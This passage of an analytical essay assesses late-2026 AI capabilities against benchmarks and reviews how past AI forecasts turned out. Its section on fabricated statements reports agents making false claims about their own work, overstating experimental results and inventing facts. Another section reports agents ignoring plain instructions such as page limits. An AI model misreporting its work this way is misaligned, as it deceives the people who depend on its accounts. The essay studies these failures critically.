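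This objection applies less to FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ForecastBench than to a collection of anecdotes, because the benchmarks' makers set the rules before anyone knew how models would do. They still cover only work that someone can score. Adamczewski and Bloom's test has another advantage, which is that all 68 problems were unsolved when they chose them, so any that models fail to solve will stay on the list.

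## Failures that have lasted

Most of the failures that remained at the end of 2026 are in work that people have to judge, such as choosing a research question or telling a strong argument from a weak one. They are the hardest cases for premise 3, that the growth reaches the task in question. But one bad result doesn't show whether models are improving at a task as fast as at software but from a lower starting point, improving more slowly, or not improving at all. That takes at least two measurements, and for several of these tasks there is only one.

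### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's November update, the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Their standards are high because designing evaluations is their job.

Even so, their ratings have gone up. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can be passable without being one METR would want to run.

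A count of useful designs can also stay at zero while models improve a lot. Suppose the chance that a design is useful rises from 0.1% to 2%. If researchers look at 20 designs each time, the chance that they find no useful ones only falls from 98% to 67%. The ratings are therefore better evidence of progress than the count. But two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

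In the update's other judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used this kind of test in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Philosophy has no answer key, so such a test has to treat human ratings as the standard, and a model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

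### Real assignments at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. Anyone who had read only the September announcement would probably have guessed a higher number. The two reports are compatible, since an agent can manage some three-day tasks with guidance and still fail half of the three-hour ones on its own.

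The rate was 23% in March, so it doubled within the year. Its log-odds (using natural logarithms) rose from −1.2 to −0.2. If the later figure is from October, the log-odds rose by about 0.15 a month, roughly half to two thirds of the pace on FrontierMath. At 0.15 a month, agents would reach 80% after another ten months and 95% after 21.

This forecast uses two data points, and the tasks behind them may have changed because researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as agents get better, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped assigning the others. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks are unlike real work.

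The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. According to Udinmwen, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. The gap is 2.4 in log-odds, or about 16 months of progress at the overall pace. Both kinds of work are technical and happen in the same company, so the unevenness isn't only between coding and judgement. The agents can also be expensive, as some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of them in a day.

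### Benchmark hours and office hours

Naam's comparison of METR's chart with data from inside companies has become the best-known argument that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. The two sources' estimates for the same models differ 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Naam also compares the workplace figures with the best model from any developer on 1 September 2026. That model's estimated time horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's workplace figure and 177 times Google's.

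Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives workplace time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. This means that agents at OpenAI fail one in five tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes.

That is surprising, because success at OpenAI falls only to 46% on tasks of around three hours, which is nearly four doublings of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, with the typical slope used earlier, the same increase in length would lower success from 80% to about 28%. The length of a real assignment therefore seems to matter less than it does on METR's tasks, and something else, perhaps vague instructions or missing background, seems to cause failures on short and long tasks alike.

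It also means the gap depends on the success rate chosen. Interpolating between OpenAI's two figures puts its 50% time horizon at a little over two hours. By a rough calculation, the gap for the same models is then about 14-fold instead of 33-fold. The larger number matters more to an employer who needs reliable work, but either is a reasonable measure of how far real work lags behind benchmarks.

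One of the three objections Naam discusses in his addendum is that Epoch's general index, which he uses to estimate METR-style time horizons for recent models, may not be the ideal measure. METR's newer task set gives the best public models a time horizon of about 40 hours. If that is at 50% success, the usual five-to-one ratio implies a time horizon of about eight hours at 80% success. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then be 40-fold rather than 133-fold.

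Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could also explain part of the 133-fold figure, which compares the best model anywhere with work done at OpenAI, but it doesn't affect the 33-fold figure.

Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but real work includes requests that rest on a mistake or need access the agent doesn't have. If 15% of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With METR's typical slope, this would make its 80% time horizon about a fifth as long. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% time horizon.

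METR has also found that its contractors take about ten times as long as engineers who know the code. If OpenAI's staff estimate a task's length by how long they would take to do it themselves, this difference alone explains a tenfold gap. If 15% of the tasks are also impossible, the two together would explain a 50-fold gap, which is more than Naam reports for the same models. So the size of the gap is less alarming for METR than it looks, and it isn't good evidence that the models lack some ability needed for real work.

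However, neither explanation accounts for a growing gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's gap grew between June and October. This is the strongest part of his argument, but it covers four months at one company.

### Choosing and inventing research

Research involves several kinds of judgement, and models are worse at some than others. One kind is recognising someone else's good idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this by asking a model which proposal is better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research.

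To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and experienced researchers rate them from 1 to 5. The raters discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters felt strongly confident. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77% of the labels. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

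Guessing would give 50% on average, and 60% isn't clearly better, because someone tossing a coin would do that well on 92 pairs about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near 50%, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50%.

This is the clearest sign among these tasks that models have not improved. If Fable 5's score of 60% reflected real ability and models had since improved by 0.15 a month in log-odds, as agents did on OpenAI's assignments, the newer models should have scored about 70%. Chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall that large. But the comparison covers only three months, and Fable 5 may have scored 60% by luck, in which case both it and the newer models were guessing.

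Even a score above 77% would mean only that a model predicts the group's preferences better than an individual researcher can. That is useful, but it doesn't require better ideas about research than the group has.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and asked them to propose research ideas in four areas. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals involved similar tasks and methods but rarely matched the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use.

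Blinded expert review suggests that a low score on such a comparison does not mean the models' ideas were better than the researchers'. Experts judged the AI proposals close to the human papers in presentation but well behind in expected success, and they rated the proposals that resembled no human paper worst of all. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, who abandon many ideas before they publish one, while the models' proposals were not filtered in this way.

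In political science, models seem to have the reverse problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two findings may not conflict, because political scientists have fairly standard methods for a given question, whereas much of AI research consists of inventing the method. The human comparison is also unusually demanding, so a model that designs better studies than a leading scholar may be close to superhuman at that part of the job, at least in political science.

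*TasteVal* (2026) provides the best evidence against a lasting weakness in research judgement. It compares 20 models with 24 human experts on eight tasks that involve designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the expert baseline. Only weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance on TASTE. A model designing an experiment can notice a bad result and change course, but choosing between two written proposals, as TASTE requires, means predicting how each would turn out.

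Models still do poorly when they have to make a discovery. In the test of invention that Owen and Bye describe, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain, and Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same generation, achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human technique, so their results show little about invention. Each round of the test needs a recent discovery that the models haven't seen, and some discoveries may be easier to find than others, so even several rounds might not give a clear trend.

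Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider this weak evidence that AI can succeed at writing research papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, five submissions give a 76% chance of at least one acceptance.

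Their own method, in which the people who wrote an unpublished paper grade the agent's attempt at the same question, avoids most of that luck. The first paper got 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 for quality, and the second got 2 for originality and 1 for quality. Both agents also ignored plain instructions, including the page limit, so their papers would have broken the conference's rules. This part of the failure should be among the first to disappear, because following a page limit doesn't take research taste and a computer could easily check it.

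Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both papers, is now several releases old. Newer evaluations are less detailed but have had similar results. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) completed its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 in September and published it in November. METR found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but still considered full automation of AI research unlikely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

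### Fabricated statements

Language models sometimes invent facts or sources and state them as confidently as true ones. This is probably their best-known fault, and it hasn't declined steadily. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model made things up on 33% of the questions in a test about real people, twice as often as the older o1.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination partly on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model that is only 10% sure scores better on average by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 75%, the model loses three points for a mistake. At exactly 75% confidence, its average gain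 and loss from answering are both 0.75 points, so answering raises its average score only above that level.

OpenAI compared two of its small models on a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, but only about a third as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer more often. So the error rate can fall quickly without any increase in correct answers, and it can also rise as models become more capable, as it did from o1 to o3. A doubling time for general capability is therefore a poor guide to how the error rate will change.

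Longer work can also cancel out a falling error rate. If a model invents one claim in 200, a report with 100 claims has a 61% chance of containing no inventions. If the model halves its error rate but writes reports twice as long, the chance is still 61%. Users who give models increasingly long jobs may notice no improvement even when the models make fewer errors per claim.

More recent tests found that agents make false claims about their own work. In the 2026 test that Welleck describes, 114 of 135 agent-written science papers (84%) failed the honesty check. This figure can't be compared with the 26% for factual questions, because one false claim is enough to fail a whole paper. Owen and Bye also found that agents overstated their results in the invention test. Such claims are harder to check than a birthday, which anyone can look up, because someone has to go through an agent's records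 to find out whether it really ran an experiment.

A careful expert who writes "we ran this test five times" has nearly always run it five times, although people also make things up and researchers exaggerate. The best humans are close to perfect at accurately reporting their own work, so models can match them but can hardly become superhuman at it.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

For several years, the ARC-AGI puzzles looked like the most persistent failure. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. Language models scored about 0% in 2020 and only about 5% in early 2024, even though the models had become enormously larger.

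In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, or 88% with much more computing power. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, and the publicly released o3 solved about 3% of it. GPT-5.2 solved more than half of it in December 2025. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions. Players have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things, and are scored on how efficiently they do so compared with people. The best models scored below 1%.

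That failure was also gone by November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to score 100% on the third version, with scores at or near the maximum on the earlier ones. The model used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

It took about five years for a model to do well on the first version, and about eight months on the third. Someone extrapolating from progress between 2020 and early 2024 would have predicted decades of failure. The puzzles don't depend on specialist knowledge or on skills that coding obviously trains, so they are good evidence that models can quickly overcome weaknesses outside their usual strengths.

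This is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the organisers choose puzzles that people can solve and current models can't, so a very low first score doesn't show that a new general weakness has appeared. Second, the puzzles, like code, can be scored automatically, and developers can practise on the public examples.

A model's first score on each new version is some evidence of whether its skill transfers. o3 had mastered the first kind of grid puzzle and should have done well on the second if it had learned a general skill of finding rules, but it did not. Later models improved on the second version within months, but people could do the new puzzles from the start.

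A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a model is good at long projects. In the same 凤凰网 article, the developer Theo Browne, who tested GPT-6.2 Astra early, calls it OpenAI's worst release ever, and the article reports a seven-day test that made no progress. Browne had already spent more than $300,000 trying to get models to rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in another language, Rust. He also praises Astra for finding problems that other models miss. One tester's impressions are weak evidence, but his project is closer than a puzzle game to the work that customers pay for.

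### A fixed lag, a slower rate or no trend

The table shows how a hundredfold gap between models' time horizons on software and on a task they do poorly would change if the software horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Time passed | Gap if the weak task improves equally fast | Gap if it improves half as fast | Gap if it doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100 | 150 | 220 |
| 1 year | 100 | 320 | 1,000 |
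| 2 years | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The difference between equal speed and half speed is obvious after two years, but after four months the gap is only 1.5 times as large at half speed. METR's estimates for single models have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Unless OpenAI's workplace figures are much more precise than that, four months of data can't show that real work improves more slowly, even if Naam is right.

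Most of the other evidence covers only one or two points in time. The invention test and the experiment with unpublished papers each cover one round, so they can't show a trend. METR's evaluation-design task has two grades a year apart, and TASTE has two rounds three months apart. OpenAI's success rate has two published values for tasks of the same length, which show improvement but not whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

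Only the TASTE results are consistent with a complete standstill. Models have clearly improved at OpenAI's assignments and somewhat at designing evaluations, both of which involve more than passing automatic tests. A fixed lag is harder to rule out, because it would produce similar results in its early stages. The evidence leans towards a slower rate, mainly because of Naam's comparison and the modest pace of improvement on OpenAI's assignments. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured in programming and mathematics also may not extend to work that is hard to verify. But the evidence is too weak to estimate the rate.

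The rate of progress probably varies even within one kind of judgement. On one measure in *TasteVal*, models' performance has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. On another, it doubles every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over two years, the first rate would multiply performance by 256 and the second by about three. Forecasts of when AI will be superhuman at "research taste" would therefore give very different dates depending on which measure was used to define it.

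## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The extrapolation argument is a forecast, and since 2021 people have made enough AI forecasts with specific dates to compare with what happened. Forecasters generally underestimated how well models would do on tests. Forecasts about jobs, and a few famous claims about when AI would overtake people, have not followed this pattern.

### What makes a forecast testable

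Nobody can show that "AI will soon be better than people at mathematics" is false, because "soon" has no deadline. To test such a claim, someone has to turn it into a question with a date, get a probability or a range from the forecaster, and decide in advance how to judge the outcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked participants to forecast the highest score any model would reach on the main FrontierMath problems by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Each person gave a middle estimate and a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. For 2025, the median expert forecast was 31%, with a typical range of 23% to 41%. The best score was 40.7%,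 just below the top of that range.

One such result proves little, since a well-calibrated 50% range should miss half the time. It takes many questions to distinguish poor forecasting from bad luck. Forecast errors on AI questions also tend to be correlated, because one strong model can beat the forecasts on several tests in the same week.

A forecast's score can depend as much on the rule for deciding the answer as on the forecast itself. The panel gave the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million award. The answer counts as "yes" only if there are credible reports of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and may take years to confirm a solution. Someone who gave a high probability for the end of 2027 could therefore get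 a bad score even if AI had solved one of the problems by then.

Careless wording can also change what a number means. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer.

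### The early contests

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast AI performance on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best model then solved about 7% of them. Forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, and the actual figure was about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters again underestimated progress in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023, and that AI experts had expected even less than the forecasters.

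The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
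| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result alone could be bad luck for the superforecasters. Luck is a less likely explanation for all four results going the same way, although the results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

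The same people who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

AI researchers have not always underestimated progress in their field. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall. By then AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. If the survey had asked only about language, the researchers would probably have looked much too cautious.

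### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In October 2026 Todd compared what several groups had predicted over the previous 18 months. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts doing somewhat better. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and he thought they were only slightly off. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

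The panel's figures support his main conclusion. The median expert predicted a score of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%, but the best model reached 94% in September 2026.

That comparison exaggerates the forecast's error, because the 94% is on the corrected version of the test. By the conversion used earlier, it corresponds to about 57% on the version the panel was thinking of. The median expert expected 55% at the end of 2027, so progress was still more than a year ahead of the forecast, but not four years ahead. Faulty problems in the original test probably made a score of 75% impossible.

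Forecasts of METR's time horizons also went out of date quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when a new forecasting round opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

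A time horizon that starts at 1.5 hours reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubles every seven months, and about 7.5 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. So the median expert answered as someone would who thought the recent acceleration was over. The same experts gave even odds that the time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Rough conversions from METR's newer tasks suggest that models may have reached eight hours by November 2026.

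Todd's ranking of the groups has less support. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on FrontierMath. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, slightly higher than the experts', and they expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028, two years before the experts did. Superforecasters did much worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, but that gap seems to have mostly closed.

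Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a round published in February 2026, in which the panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on that forecasting benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. By July several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

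Matching superforecasters falls short of beating them, and the Institute had to estimate how they would do now because it had last collected their predictions in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest with current human forecasts. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to rule out luck. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. The experts' forecast of 2030 looks late, while 2028 could still turn out to be about right.

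### Mathematics and Todd's own forecasts

The largest miss in these records is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

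Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. People who expect uneven progress often point to this kind of barrier, though it hardly slowed the models in mathematics. But a computer can check proofs, so his error is weaker evidence about work that people have to judge.

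Todd says he predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He probably means 2025, since the panel's dates were 2025, 2027 and 2030. If so, his forecast was almost the same as the median expert's. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his range and two as much too slow. He did better on time horizons, predicting six hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 when most people expected about three.

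He blames his early forecasts partly on indecision. At the start of 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to its old pace, so he often chose a number halfway between. That was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it meant he would predict too little progress if the faster trend continued and too much if it didn't.

### People who expected fast progress

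Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3 results where available.

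| Question | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
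| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good overall. Four of the five test results came in above the median forecast and one below. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would come in above it about one time in five. On FrontierMath the group's forecast was almost exactly right, whereas the panel's median expert, forecasting about half a year later with more recent data, predicted 31%.

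Different starting points may explain part of this. The panel saw a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own testing, while the survey listed o3's 24%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, as a known weakness of expert surveys.

Respondents who expected all-round superhuman machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to their views on long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about whether superhuman performance is only a few years away.

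Cotra came third in that survey, but a forecast she made in January 2026 looked too low within two months. The longest time horizon at 50% success was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March she guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

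On METR's newer tasks, the best public models had a time horizon of around 40 hours in November, which is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The two sets of tasks differ and the year isn't over, but so far her March correction seems too large.

### AI 2027 and its makers' new dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's creators, found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

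At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it places a year after publication would happen about 18 months after publication, and at 75%, about 16 months after. The events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

These percentages depend on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got 65% on the February data, but averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's model, or 0.66 times the pace in the graph it published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the score on SWE-Bench Verified rose 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13.

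Even 65% is an impressive result for such an aggressive scenario. Todd notes that the scenario shows the course its creators thought most likely, and that their median forecast was later.

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, at least those that don't need a body.

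Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They take this as a sign that the model's forecasts were too slow. But if the total acceleration were 1.3 times, METR's lowest plausible figure, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times, which would be far less surprising.

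The forecasts are still open, and the one about a superhuman AI researcher will be hard to settle. The group describes that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. No company is likely to make that choice in public, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether AI had reached that point.

The panel's views are very far from these. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they would, the median date for that agreement was 2050. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's standard is also lower, since a system has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals at most non-physical work, rather than the top experts. The two groups can't both be well calibrated here, and by the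 end of 2027 it should be clearer which was badly wrong.

### Predictions that came too early

The most famous failed forecasts erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, five of which had reached their dates by September. It counts four of those as wrong and one as right, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of the success rate for AI forecasts in general.

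In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added it might take ten. The Ledger marks the prediction as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

Those figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't directly test his reason for it, which was about AI's ability, not employment. Testing that would require comparing AI with radiologists on the same scans and on the rest of a radiologist's work. Hospitals are short of radiologists, and they could remain so even if a model read scans better than radiologists do.

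Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The Ledger calls this a miss. On the natural reading of his claim, that is correct, since the best models were still worse than superforecasters at one measurable skill, forecasting, in October 2025. But "increasingly likely" could mean 20% or 90%, and he proposed no test of intelligence. He was more precise about 2030, putting the probability that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by then at about 100%.

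Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. The Ledger is surely right to call the 90% claim a miss for 2025 if it covers all the code in the world. Narayanan observed that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies by some point in 2026, so for those companies the claim came true within roughly the 18 months that Todd's rule allows.

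Todd's rule is much less reliable for the broadest claims. Musk's deadline passed almost a year ago, and models that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem still choose research questions badly. Amodei's broad forecast was that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which leaves one year.

### Test scores, revenue and jobs

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analysed an earlier tournament on the website Metaculus, in which prize money gave forecasters a reason to be careful. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

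Revenue has been a clear exception. Most respondents to the AI Digest survey assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, measured from a more up-to-date starting figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

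Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on jobs or total output by now, and it hasn't had one. They deserve only modest credit for this, because it is usually safe to forecast little change in a large economy over 18 months.

The harder questions about jobs can't be settled yet. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

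Test scores depend only on the model, but effects on jobs also depend on adoption, the slow last stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. To explain this difference, a superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He was discussing self-driving taxis, which face new rules in each city. The median expert expected them to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, and the median superforecaster expected 2%.

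Epoch AI suggests that people did better at forecasting benchmark scores partly because they had more past results to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores are published with dates, but nobody publishes a similar record of how much AI has changed the work of a hospital or a school.

### Which methods did best

In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual did worse than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the rule either. Much of this result comes from questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that extending a trend works equally well for AI.

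The accuracy of AI forecasts has depended most on which past period they extended. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and tested how well its trend would have predicted the latest year. The prediction would have been too low, and including data from before 2023 would have made it lower still. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours and Cotra's of 24 hours were similarly too low because they gave most of the weight to the older, slower trend. Ge and colleagues' forecast was worse because they also expected growth to stop.

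The most accurate forecasters in 2025 and 2026 mostly assumed that the recent, faster trend would continue, and it did. That assumption would have failed badly if progress had returned to its older pace, so two years of success don't prove that extrapolating from the recent trend is the better rule.

Extrapolation can overshoot, as it did on SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents forecast a score of nearly 90%, reasoning that scores rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. The median forecast was a rise of 1.06 in log-odds (natural logarithms), but the actual rise was 0.51. On Cybench, the forecast rise was 1.11 and the actual rise was 2.14. Using the same method in the same year, the group expected about twice the actual progress on one test and about half of it on the other. Anyone who extrapolates a single weak task should expect errors at least that large.

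### Questions that come with a benchmark

Nearly all the underestimates in this record are about tasks that already had a benchmark. Organisers prefer such questions because they are easy to settle, but benchmarks are not a random sample of what AI can't do. One expert on the panel said that older benchmarks were often "just within reach for current AI" when they appeared. Benchmarks like that are likely to show fast progress, and developers then train for them.

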